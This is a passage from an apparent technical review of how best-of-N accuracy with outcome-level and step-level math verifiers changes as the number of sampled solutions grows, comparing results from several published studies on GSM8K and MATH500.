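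Within the tested range, measuring the top of the ranking was only slightly better than simpler measures at predicting where a cap on N would help. In a second data set, with 32 answers per question, Gui and colleagues used half of the questions to decide whether to cap N and the other half to see whether the cap helped. They tried 13 reward models on five tasks, and the top-ranked answers were worse than average in six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation and none in math. Correctness among the top eighth of answers predicted where a cap would help with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for plain ranking accuracy, a difference within the margin of error.

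## Outcome-level and step-level verifiers on competition math

The verifier whose accuracy peaked at 400 samples was trained only to predict whether a whole solution ended in the right answer. A verifier that judges the reasoning more closely should overrate fewer wrong solutions, which could move the peak to a larger N or remove it. Cobbe and colleagues tried a mild version of this in 2021 by changing how often the verifier gives a score.

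### Scoring every token or only the finished solution

They compared their usual verifier, which gives a score after every token, with one that gives a single score at the end of the solution. Both were trained on the same labels, so both are outcome-level verifiers. The token-level verifier's task is harder because it must predict from a partial solution how the whole will turn out, and it learned more slowly at first. But it overtook the solution-level verifier and was still improving late in training. By then the solution-level verifier had begun to overfit, fitting its training solutions at the expense of new problems.

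Cobbe and colleagues suspect that scoring every token pushes the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the final answers. This fits their finding that, with 20% dropout, the solution-level verifier did about as well as the token-level one. Scoring every token therefore seems to help largely by reducing overfitting, which dropout also does.

Cobbe and colleagues made these comparisons with 100 solutions per test problem (300 for token-level scores with dropout), fewer than the 400 at which accuracy peaked. A solution-level verifier might peak earlier, since it overfits more, but they plotted no selection curve for it. The tie at 100 samples doesn't show whether it does, because two verifiers can perform similarly up to some N and then diverge.

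### Grade-school math with 96 samples

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared outcome-level and step-level verifiers directly. The DeepMind team used 70-billion-parameter models and drew 96 solutions to each of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

Their outcome-level verifier predicts after each step whether the solution will reach the right answer. For the step-level verifier, annotators looked for the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before it counted as correct and every later step as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions, all to training problems that majority voting had got wrong. Because this was very little data for a model of this size, Uesato and colleagues started the step-level verifier from the trained outcome-level one and trained it further with a low learning rate. The two verifiers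 therefore shared most of their training, which makes similar results more likely.

The two verifiers performed similarly. The final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the outcome-level verifier, 14.1% with the step-level verifier, and 22.3% with majority voting. The verifiers differed by about nine problems, which could easily be due to chance.

Uesato and colleagues offer an explanation other than shared training. On 913 steps, the outcome-level verifier's predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels, on which it had trained, only 77% of the time. Some of this gap is trivial, because the early steps of a solution that later goes wrong are still fine, and no verifier can foresee the mistake. But the pattern also held at the last step, where the two labels differ only if a solution reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The researchers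 suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer and check against it. They also warn that the pattern may be specific to problems like these, where faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right number.

Every result in the paper uses 96 samples, so it has no selection curve. The program adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer, picks the answer with the highest total, and submits the best-scoring solution that gives it. This lowered the error by about one percentage point compared with plain best-of-N, which submits the top-scored solution. As with the 2021 vote among top solutions, a single overrated solution has little effect, because it adds at most 1 to its answer's total, while five correct samples scored 0.5 each add 2.5. Accuracy with this method would probably have started to decline at a larger N than with best-of-N,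 if at all.

Neither verifier helped much on harder problems. Uesato and colleagues also tested the models, without further training, on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH. The error rate was 67.6% with majority voting, 65.4% with the outcome-level verifier and 67.7% with the step-level verifier.

### GPT-4 verifiers and 1,860 samples

Lightman and colleagues then compared the two kinds of verifier on competition problems, with about 80 times as many step labels. Their generator and both verifiers started from the base version of GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it with human feedback to be an assistant, and all three received further pretraining on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text.

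The outcome-level verifier closely follows the token-level design of 2021. Lightman and colleagues trained it on 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, without dropout or the extra text-prediction task, and used its score after the last token as the score of the solution. The step-level verifier learned to predict the human label at the end of each step. They deliberately stopped labelling each solution at the first wrong step. As a result, step labels and outcome labels carry the same information for a correct solution, and for a wrong one, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

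For the main test they drew 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems, 930,000 in all. They also ran a smaller test, with 100 samples, on questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics contests. These exams came out after the models' pretraining data was compiled. The table shows both results alongside the 2022 result, with errors converted to accuracy.

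| Test set | Problems | Samples per problem | Outcome-level verifier | Step-level verifier | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (2022) | 1,319 | 96 | 85.2% | 85.9% | 77.7% |
| MATH500 (2023) | 500 | 1,860 | 72.4% | 78.2% | 69.6% |
| AP and AMC exams (2023) | 234 | 100 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

On MATH500 the step-level verifier solved 391 problems and the outcome-level one 362. The gap of 29 is unlikely to be luck. Even if the two verifiers had failed on entirely different problems, the standard error of the difference would be only about 16 problems, and they must have failed on many of the same ones, which makes it smaller. The outcome-level verifier solved only 14 more problems than majority voting, a lead Lightman and colleagues call slight.

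The step-level verifier was ahead at every N, and its lead grew with N. Lightman and colleagues do not describe either curve as peaking. This is good evidence against a sizeable decline for the step-level verifier up to 1,860 samples. The evidence is weaker for the outcome-level verifier, because the lead could grow with N whether the outcome-level curve rose slowly, stayed flat or dipped a little at the end.

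The 2021 verifier and the outcome-level verifier of 2023 are the same kind of model. Both score every token, learned from final answers alone, and trained on 100 solutions per problem. Yet accuracy fell visibly after 400 samples with the 2021 verifier, while Lightman and colleagues mention no overall fall with the 2023 verifier at more than four times that number. So an outcome-level verifier doesn't have to produce an early peak in the overall curve. The 2023 verifier was far larger, the problems were different, and there were about 12,000 training problems instead of 7,500. Any of these differences could have moved the peak, and no experiment separates them.

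Voting also helped less than in 2021. Lightman and colleagues combined their step-level verifier with the weighted vote from the 2022 work and saw no noticeable improvement. If overrated wrong solutions had often received the highest score, adding up the scores for each answer should have corrected some of those errors.

The step-level verifier could also find very rare correct solutions. In Lightman and colleagues' appendix, the generator solves one trigonometry problem only 0.1% of the time, so 1,860 samples should contain about two correct solutions, and the verifier ranked a correct one first. They chose this example because it went well, but it shows why pools this large are worth searching when the verifier is good enough.

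### The easiest fifth of the problems

In an appendix, Lightman and colleagues split the problems into fifths by how often the generator solves them. They report that the step-level verifier was better at every difficulty level, and that extra samples helped most on the hardest fifth. On the easiest fifth, the outcome-level verifier's accuracy decreased slightly as N grew, while the step-level verifier's accuracy on the same solutions did not. They attribute the decrease to adversarial solutions that fool the outcome-level verifier, the explanation Cobbe and colleagues gave in 2021.

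The decline appeared on the easy problems, where accuracy has little room to rise as N grows but can fall. Even a small pool nearly always includes a correct solution, and it often has no wrong one for the verifier to pick. One problem in the appendix has a solve rate of 93.5%, so a pool of ten solutions to it has a 51% chance of containing no wrong ones. A pool of 1,860 contains about 120 wrong solutions, and the verifier has to rank at least one correct solution above all of them.

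On a hard problem, the extra samples also bring the first correct solutions. If these gains exceed the losses, accuracy still rises. The outcome-level verifier may therefore have been just as easy to fool in the other four fifths, where accuracy did not decline.

The same arithmetic hides the easiest fifth in the overall curve. The figures in this table are made up.

| Fifth of the problems | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
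|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Second | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Third | 80% | 85% | 87% |
| Fourth | 45% | 54% | 59% |
| Hardest | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| All problems | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.8% |

Between 10 and 1,000 samples, accuracy on the easiest fifth of problems falls by four points. This lowers overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, while the hardest fifth alone raises it by 2.8, so the bottom row on its own shows a rising curve. As in the earlier example with misjudged easy problems, overall accuracy would start to fall only once the gains on the other problems had run out. With the same verifier, that would happen later on a harder test set and earlier on an easier one.

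The decline on the easiest fifth of problems is weak evidence by itself. A fifth of 500 problems is 100, so a slight decrease may be two or three problems, and Lightman and colleagues give no figures for it in their text. At the largest N, the curve is also based on close to a single draw of solutions. The comparison with the step-level verifier is more convincing, because both verifiers ranked the same pools and only the outcome-level one got worse.

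The AP exam results hint at the same pattern. Majority voting got 72% to 82% correct on the three exams, and the outcome-level verifier did worse on all of them, by as much as 11 points in calculus. On the AMC contests, voting got only 32.8% correct and the outcome-level verifier got 49.1%. So the outcome-level verifier helped only where the most frequent answer was usually wrong. The step-level verifier beat voting on all four tests. These test sets are small, though (the 11 points in calculus are five questions), and results at a single N can't show whether accuracy declines as N grows.

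A step-level verifier can still accept a wrong solution, and when only one step is bad, it has to miss only that step. Lightman and colleagues print four wrong solutions that their verifier accepted, most of them with mistakes in counting or algebra. In one, the generator claims that a sequence repeats every 12 terms when it repeats every 10. The generator solves each of these four problems less than a fifth of the time. On problems like these, more samples also bring more correct solutions, so such mistakes could easily go unnoticed in the accuracy curves.

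### Were the two training sets comparable?

The obvious objection to the large-scale comparison is that the two verifiers trained on completely different solutions. The outcome-level verifier trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random. The step-level verifier trained on solutions chosen to be difficult for it, only about 14% of which reach the right answer.

How Lightman and colleagues chose those solutions matters a lot for whether accuracy peaks. Nearly all the step labels come from ten rounds of collection. In each round they sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with their best step-level verifier so far, and sent the top-ranked solutions with wrong final answers to human labellers. These are the solutions that would have made best-of-N fail. Because they retrained the step-level verifier between rounds, it was repeatedly trained on its own worst mistakes,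 while the outcome-level verifier got no such training.

That alone might explain why only the outcome-level verifier got worse on easy problems. Its 100 random solutions to a problem with a 98% solve rate would include about two wrong ones, so its training data had few examples of mistakes on easy problems. Lightman and colleagues explain the general advantage of step labels differently. An outcome-level verifier has to infer where a wrong solution went wrong, which is hardest on difficult problems, where most solutions contain a mistake somewhere. This is a good reason to expect a gap on hard problems, but it less obviously explains a decline on easy ones.

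Lightman and colleagues raise the objection themselves. They say that each training set was their best attempt with that kind of supervision, and argue that training the outcome-level verifier on the human-labelled solutions alone would have been a poor test because so many of those solutions are wrong. When they mixed them with random solutions, the outcome-level verifier did not improve. This is some evidence that training on difficult solutions isn't the only explanation, but they report the result in half a sentence and don't mention whether the mixture changed the decline on the easiest fifth.

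Their other answer is a separate experiment in which the training solutions are the same.

### Three kinds of label on the same solutions

Human labels were too expensive for this, so Lightman and colleagues used the large step-level verifier as the labeller and trained much smaller verifiers on its judgements. The small models had about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. A small generator produced between 1 and 200 solutions per training problem, drawn at random without any selection for difficulty, and each set of solutions got three kinds of label:

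- step labels from the large verifier, up to the first step it considers wrong
- one label per solution from the large verifier, which counts a solution as correct only if every step is
- one label per solution from checking the final answer

A step counted as wrong if the large verifier assigned it more than a 20% chance of being negative. The threshold was this low because the large verifier was slightly biased towards rating steps as correct.

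With 500 samples per test problem, the small verifiers trained on step labels did clearly better than both outcome-level groups at every training set size. Lightman and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of the best verifier of each kind, trained on 200 solutions per problem, from one sample to about 1,000, with the average and spread over three training runs. Outcome labels from the large verifier worked noticeably better than those from final answers.

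The gap between the two outcome-level verifiers comes from solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A verifier trained on final-answer labels learns to score such reasoning highly, even though it may lead to a wrong answer on another problem. Lightman and colleagues think these solutions are more common in MATH than they would be in other fields, so they regard the outcome labels from the large verifier as the fairer baseline. They leave the choice of baseline to the reader, but step labels beat both.

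The experiment is good evidence that step labels make a better verifier when everything else is equal. The labels came from a step-level verifier, which could have biased the comparison towards the small step-level verifiers by passing on its blind spots to them. However, a script graded the small verifiers' choices against the reference answers, so any that copied a mistake would have lost points for it.

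The small-scale comparison is much weaker evidence about declines. Lightman and colleagues discuss only which of the three curves is higher, and they don't split the results by difficulty. They report a decline for one kind of verifier and none for the other only on the easiest fifth of problems in the large-scale comparison, where the two verifiers were also trained on different solutions. They didn't train an outcome-level verifier on its own top-ranked mistakes and plot its accuracy on easy problems up to 1,860 samples, which would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of how the training solutions were selected.

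### Why the 2022 comparison came out even

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the tie on GSM8K to the amount of step-level data, since in their small-scale experiments a few step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels. This is plausible, given that Uesato and colleagues had step labels on only 1,560 solutions. But the explanation that Uesato and colleagues gave, that an outcome-level verifier on grade-school problems already learns to check the steps, would also account for the tie. Neither group tested whether more step labels on GSM8K would open a gap between the verifiers, which should happen if the limit was data but not if the reason was the type of problem.

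Results from later work with many automatic labels are mixed. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers with 8 billion parameters on data from two generators, with about 1.5 million step labels for each, and tested them on GSM8K and MATH500. With solutions from a Mistral model, accuracy kept rising with N for every verifier except the outcome-level one. With solutions from a DeepSeek model, the outcome-level verifier was very strong on GSM8K, which fits the idea that step labels add little on easy problems. On MATH500, accuracy with the DeepSeek model rose only slightly between 4 and 64 samples. The paper reports reward hacking at large N but does not say that it was limited to the outcome-level verifier.

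## Peaks reported with other verifiers, 2024 and 2025

Zhang, Wang and colleagues report reward hacking (wrong solutions being selected because of inflated scores) at large N. Their tables give accuracy at 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples for 61 selection curves on GSM8K and MATH500, so readers can check how much accuracy fell. Cobbe and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues plotted their curves without printing the accuracy at each N.

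### Four labels for the same step

For each of their two main generators, Zhang, Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per training problem and continued each solution 16 times from every step. Suppose 4 of the 16 continuations from some step reach the right answer. They trained four kinds of verifier, which would learn different things from this:

- The *soft label* is the share of continuations that succeed, 0.25.
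- The *hard label* is 1, because at least one continuation succeeds.
- The *entropy-regularized label*, their own proposal, lies between the two.
- The outcome-level verifier ignores the continuations and learns only whether the original solution ended in the right answer.

With q for the share that succeed, the entropy-regularized label is

(1/η) · ln(1 − q + q·e^η).

This gives the soft label when η is close to 0 and approaches the hard label as η grows. For q = 0.25, the label is 0.48 at η = 2, which they used for data from a Mistral model, and 0.86 at η = 10, which they used for data from a DeepSeek model. They raise the label above q because a mediocre generator may usually fail even from a good step, so a plain average would undervalue the step.

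The main verifiers all started from Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The step-level verifiers score a solution by its lowest step score. For most settings, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran five seeds and report the mean and standard deviation, but they don't say whether a new seed meant new solutions, a retrained verifier or both.

### Accuracy at each N

This table shows results, in percentages, for the entropy-regularized and outcome-level verifiers with three generators of about 7 billion parameters. For Mistral-MetaMath and DeepSeek-Math-Instruct, the verifiers trained on the generator's own solutions. For DeepSeek-Math-RL, a stronger model, they trained on Mistral-MetaMath's solutions.

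| Test set | Generator | Verifier | One answer | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | Step-level | 78.09 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| GSM8K | Mistral | Outcome-level | 78.09 | 84.2 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Instruct | Step-level | 82.03 | 86.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Instruct | Outcome-level | 82.03 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 89.5 |
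| GSM8K | DeepSeek-RL | Step-level | 88.17 | 89.46 | 89.91 | 90.22 | 90.45 | 90.67 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-RL | Outcome-level | 88.17 | 88.77 | 89.09 | 89.01 | 89.01 | 88.10 |
| MATH500 | Mistral | Step-level | 29.4 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 39.1 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| MATH500 | Mistral | Outcome-level | 29.4 | 34.3 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 39.2 | 39.3 |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-Instruct | Step-level | 42.8 | 50.8 | 52.1 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 53.5 |
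| MATH500 | DeepSeek-Instruct | Outcome-level | 42.8 | 49.2 | 50.1 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-RL | Step-level | 51.0 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 57.0 |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-RL | Outcome-level | 51.0 | 52.6 | 55.0 | 55.2 | 55.0 | 53.4 |

With the Mistral generator, every curve rises at every step, including the outcome-level one and those for the soft-label and hard-label verifiers, which the table leaves out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues write that accuracy improves for "most models", but none of the 8B verifiers is an exception.

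With DeepSeek-Instruct, GSM8K accuracy again rises at every step for all four verifiers. On MATH500, where the researchers first mention reward hacking, two curves end below their peaks. From 32 to 64 samples, the soft-label verifier falls from 51.2% to 50.9% and the outcome-level verifier from 51.6% to 51.5%. Both falls are smaller than the standard deviations, which are between 0.5 and 0.9 points, so neither shows a real decline by itself and the two curves are plateaus.

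### Small verifiers and stronger generators

The larger falls come from two changes to the set-up, the first of which is a smaller verifier. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained verifiers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with entropy-regularized labels, accuracy on MATH500 peaked at 37.0% with 16 samples and fell to 36.3% with 64. They call this severe reward hacking and put the drop at about 2%, but their table shows a fall of 0.7 points, so they may have meant 2% in relative terms. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the five seeds, is about 0.5 points. With hard labels, accuracy also peaked at 16 samples, then fell by 0.4 points.

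With a 3-billion-parameter verifier trained on the same data, accuracy on MATH500 rose without declining, from 35.6% at N = 4 to 41.9% at N = 64, slightly higher than with the 8B verifier. The clearest effect of the 1B verifier's smaller size is that accuracy stopped improving after 16 samples, while it gained another two or three points with the two larger verifiers. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) also reports that best-of-N accuracy improves with verifier size, for both outcome-level and step-level verifiers.

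The second change is a generator stronger than the one whose solutions the verifier learned from. OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, a model finetuned on 14 million math problems, solves 66.2% of MATH500 with one answer. Verifiers trained on solutions from DeepSeek-Instruct, which solves 42.8%, gave these results:

| Verifier | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-regularized | 69.1 | 70.4 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 70.4 |
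| Soft-label | 67.5 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Hard-label | 69.2 | 69.2 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 68.8 |

After N = 16, accuracy falls by 1.0 points with the soft-label verifier and 0.9 points with the hard-label verifier. If the five seeds are independent, both declines are more than twice their standard error, making them the best-supported in the paper, although measuring from the highest of five values slightly exaggerates any decline. With the entropy-regularized verifier, accuracy is flat from N = 8.

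Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker gains to the automatic labels, which record whether the weaker model could finish from a given step. If it usually couldn't, the step gets a low label, and the verifier then gives low scores to the same kind of step when a stronger model takes it and finishes correctly. This is plausible, and it would lower the scores of good solutions to the hardest problems in particular. But it explains low accuracy at every N better than it explains a fall in accuracy as N grows. Accuracy falls only if the highest-scoring solutions are worse than the ones just below them, and nobody checked that here.

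The paper's largest drop in accuracy is 1.8 points (nine problems), from a peak at N = 16, for DeepSeek-RL on MATH500 with the outcome-level verifier. With the same generator and verifier on GSM8K, accuracy peaks at N = 8, then falls one point (13 problems) to about that of a single answer. With the step-level verifier, accuracy keeps rising on both test sets.

These figures deserve more caution than the others. The table they come from has no standard deviations, and every MATH500 value in it is a multiple of 0.2, which one run on 500 problems would give and an average of five runs usually wouldn't. In another experiment in the paper, which has the same signs of being a single run, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained eight verifiers on MATH with different values of η. Accuracy at 64 samples was 1.2 points below its peak for η = 0.1, 5 and 8, but did not decline for 1, 2, 10, 15 or 20. It's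 hard to see why η would produce that pattern, so falls of about a point in a single run are probably noise. The 1.8-point fall is a bit larger, and the simultaneous fall on GSM8K is further evidence that it's real, but it could still disappear in a repeat with more seeds.

### Math-Shepherd up to 256 samples

The hard-label method comes from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). They sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of two models, removed duplicates and continued each solution eight times from every step. This gave labels for about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions. Their selection curves run from 1 to 256 samples.

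For the largest models, accuracy rises across the whole range of N. With LLaMA2-70B as both generator and verifier on GSM8K, the step-level verifier reached 93.2% at 256 samples, against 91.8% for an outcome-level verifier and 88.0% for majority voting. On MATH500, with a 34-billion-parameter verifier, the corresponding figures were 44.5%, 40.4% and 39.4%. The step-level verifier's lead over the other two methods grew with N on both test sets, as it did for Lightman and colleagues.

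Wang and colleagues report that accuracy with 7-billion-parameter verifiers trends downward as the number of candidates rises. This is the earliest reported decline for a step-level verifier in the works covered here, but they describe it only in one clause and a plot, and don't state the N at which accuracy starts to fall or the size of the fall. The 7B results appear to be for GSM8K, since the 70B curve plotted beside them is. They also found that a larger verifier helped a smaller generator a great deal, while a smaller verifier on a larger generator did worse than majority voting.

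A later experiment in the same paper is consistent with the explanation that Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave for stronger generators. Wang and colleagues used a 7B verifier as the reward signal to train a Mistral generator further with reinforcement learning, then used the same kind of verifier to choose among 256 of its solutions. On MATH500, the step-level verifier beat majority voting by 37.3% to 35.1% before this training but lost by 41.1% to 42.3% afterwards. The outcome-level verifier also lost, with 41.3%. The generator had become stronger relative to the verifiers. But it had also learned to produce solutions that this verifier scores highly, which may have contributed to the losses, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

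The verifier did worse still with newer models. When Zhang and colleagues at Qwen tested the released 7B version of Math-Shepherd on 64 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, it reached 79.6% on MATH500, compared with 84.2% for majority voting. A verifier built from a newer Qwen model and trained on the Math-Shepherd labels matched voting, so the labels were more useful than the first result suggests. Because these results cover only one N, they don't show whether either verifier had passed a peak.

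### V-STaR: flat from 16 samples

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, sampled 16 solutions per training problem and finetuned the generator on the correct ones, and did this for three rounds. They then trained an outcome-level verifier on all 48 solutions per problem with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to assign a higher probability to the better text in a pair. Each pair was a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. The verifier scores a solution by the probability it assigns to the text.

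With 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 models on GSM8K, accuracy stopped rising at about 16 samples and stayed level up to 64. Hosseini and colleagues then drew 1,000 solutions per problem. The verifier was far better than majority voting up to 64 samples, but the gap shrank slightly beyond that. They compare this to the decay that Cobbe and colleagues found. However, the gap may have shrunk because majority voting kept improving while the verifier's accuracy stayed flat, so this curve counts as a plateau unless its accuracy values turn out to fall.

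Hosseini and colleagues also trained a verifier in the 2021 style, as a classifier, on the same solutions. On GSM8K it could not make effective use of more than four candidates. The 2021 verifier peaked at 400, although both are outcome-level verifiers of similar size, trained on final answers. One likely cause is that Hosseini and colleagues used LoRA, which saves compute by training small add-on matrices and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. They limit their claim that DPO is better to verifiers trained with LoRA.

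Their paper also contributes a cleaner way of drawing the curve. Instead of averaging over random subsets of a pool, they compute the average over all subsets exactly. Sort a pool of M solutions by score, and let α₀ be 1 if the top one is correct and 0 otherwise, α₁ the same for the second, and so on. If no two scores tie, then

A(N) = Σᵢ αᵢ · C(M − i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and i runs from 0 to M − N. The fraction is the chance that a random subset of N solutions has the solution at position i as its best. This removes the noise from drawing subsets, but the noise from having only one pool remains. The top solution has weight N/M, so at N = 64 in a pool of 128, half of the estimate for each problem depends on whether a single solution is correct. In the pool of 1,000, that solution counts for only 6.4% at the same N.

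### General-purpose reward models

Results are mixed on whether verifiers trained on chat preferences, rather than on the correctness of math answers, peak early. Brown and colleagues tested three ways of choosing among up to 10,000 solutions from two Llama-3 models: taking the solution ArmoRM scored highest, majority voting, and voting weighted by ArmoRM's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples on both GSM8K and MATH, while coverage kept rising past 95%.

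The largest accuracy gain for any of these methods between 100 and 10,000 samples on MATH was 0.9 points, or about one problem out of 128. The other methods gained less or lost a little, so ArmoRM's accuracy could have declined slightly. It could not have declined much, since Brown and colleagues describe all the curves as plateaus.

Best-of-100 mostly picks from the top few percent of a problem's solutions, and best-of-10,000 from the top few hundredths of a percent. If accuracy is the same for both, then on average ArmoRM's very highest scores are no better or worse a sign of correctness than its other high scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 84 of the 128 GSM8K problems more than 75% of the time, so accuracy had a lot of room to fall if ArmoRM had strongly favoured some kind of wrong solution.

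Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found the kind of decline that Brown and colleagues did not. They drew 20,000 solutions per problem from small generators and scored them with OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the score of the selected solution kept rising. They don't report the N at which accuracy peaked, but they report results at 8,192 samples for four reward models. These results use Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, as the generator and are given as the percentage lift in accuracy over a single answer.

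| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.61 ± 1.13 | +3.32 ± 3.98 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.10 ± 1.08 | +15.36 ± 4.27 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.12 ± 0.95 | +41.74 ± 4.35 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.12 ± 0.96 | +21.72 ± 4.19 |

Using OASST to choose among 8,192 solutions gave lower accuracy than picking one at random. The loss is about five times its error margin, which is much stronger evidence of a decline than anything in the tables of Zhang, Wang and colleagues. With the other three reward models, accuracy stayed above that of a single answer, so it did not collapse, but it could have peaked earlier, for example at 100 or 1,000 samples. On MATH, OASST made no measurable difference.

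Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a critical value. Best-of-N is at most N times as likely to return a given solution as a single sample is, so the verifier's mean squared error on the solutions it selects can be up to N times its error on single samples. At N = 8,192, even a tiny average error allows a large error on the selected solutions. This bound describes the worst case, and the results for ArmoRM suggest that a decent reward model does much better.

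Instead of always taking the top score, Huang and colleagues set a threshold for each problem from the scores in the pool, then go through solutions one at a time and accept each with a probability that grows with its margin over the threshold. A solution with a wildly inflated score can still win, but it no longer wins every time it is in the pool. On GSM8K with OASST, this turned the loss of 5.61% into a gain of 0.87 ± 0.94, so it prevented the loss but showed no clear benefit from using the reward model. With ArmoRM and Llama-RM, ordinary best-of-N was slightly ahead on GSM8K, within the error margins. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, since they used its best setting for each case but kept best-of-N at 8,192 samples instead of its best N.

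### The reported peaks side by side

The table puts these results next to those of 2021 and 2023. A blank means the researchers give no figure. The accuracies are percentages and can't be compared between rows with different generators. "Matched" means the verifier was trained on the generator's own solutions. "Stronger" means the generator was better than the model whose solutions the verifier was trained on.

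| Verifier | Kind | Training labels | Test set (problems) | Largest N | N at the peak | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy at largest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, 6B | Outcome-level | Final answers, 100 solutions per problem | GSM8K (1,319) | 3,200 | 400 | | |
| Lightman and colleagues | Outcome-level | Final answers, 100 solutions per problem | MATH500 (500) | 1,860 | None reported | | 72.4 |
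| Lightman and colleagues | Step-level | About 800,000 human step labels | MATH500 (500) | 1,860 | None reported | | 78.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, 70B | Step-level | Automatic, 170,000 solutions | GSM8K (1,319) | 256 | Still rising | | 93.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B | Step-level | Automatic | GSM8K, apparently | 256 | Falls, N not given | | |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 7B | Outcome-level | Final answers, 48 solutions per problem | GSM8K (1,319) | 1,000 | Flat from 16 to 64, unclear after | | |
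| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 8B, matched | Step-level, entropy-regularized | 1.5 million automatic step labels | MATH500 (500) | 64 | Still rising | | 41.3 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 1B, matched | Step-level, entropy-regularized | 1.5 million automatic step labels | MATH500 (500) | 64 | 16 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 8B, stronger | Step-level, hard-label | 1.5 million automatic step labels | MATH500 (500) | 64 | 16 | 69.7 | 68.8 |
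| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 8B, stronger | Outcome-level | Final answers, about 260,000 solutions | GSM8K (1,319) | 64 | 8 | 89.09 | 88.10 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 8B, stronger | Outcome-level | Final answers, about 260,000 solutions | MATH500 (500) | 64 | 16 | 55.2 | 53.4 |
| Brown and colleagues, ArmoRM | General-purpose | Human preferences | MATH (128) | 10,000 | Flat from about 100 | | |
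| Huang and colleagues, OASST | General-purpose | Human preferences | GSM8K (1,319) | 8,192 | Falls, N not given | | |

Whether a verifier scores whole solutions or individual steps doesn't determine where accuracy peaks. With outcome-level verifiers, accuracy peaked at 8, 16 and 400 samples, and one verifier had no reported peak by 1,860. With step-level verifiers, accuracy either rose up to the largest number of samples tested or peaked at 16, even with the same labels and test set. The peaks at 8 and 16 all involved either a very small verifier or a generator stronger than the one that produced the training data. The 2021 verifier, which peaked at 400 samples, fits neither description well, since it was as large as the model that generated its training data and judged solutions from that same model.

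There is some evidence, from only a few direct comparisons, that step-level verifiers are less prone to decline. With DeepSeek-RL, accuracy fell on both test sets with the outcome-level verifier but not with the step-level ones, apparently in a single run. Lightman and colleagues saw the same difference on the easiest fifth of their problems. Most of the other rows differ in generator, verifier size and test set at once.

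Some newer papers don't report the figures needed for the peak columns. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests five values of N from 8 to 128 and gives only the average accuracy over them. Averaging can hide a decline almost completely. With DeepSeek-RL on MATH500, the outcome-level verifier averages 54.2% over its five values of N and the hard-label verifier averages 54.6%, but at N = 64 they are 2.2 points apart because accuracy has fallen with only one of them.

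The curves that were still rising at 64 samples are no evidence against a later peak. The 2021 curve would also have looked like a steady rise if Cobbe and colleagues had stopped at 64. By the bound from Gui and colleagues, a defect in the top 0.01% of a verifier's ranking can lower accuracy by at most 0.64 points at N = 64, or about three problems on MATH500. The peaks at 8 and 16 are also imprecise because Zhang, Wang and colleagues doubled N at each step, so a peak at 16 could lie anywhere between 8 and 32.

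## How the amount of training data moves the peak

Several studies show that training a verifier on more solutions raises its accuracy at a fixed N. More data might also move the peak to a larger N, because the verifier should overrate fewer wrong solutions. Testing this requires selection curves for several verifiers that differ only in how much data they learned from. No math study covered here has published such curves, so the best evidence on whether the peak moves comes from work on chat preferences.

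### Accuracy at a fixed N

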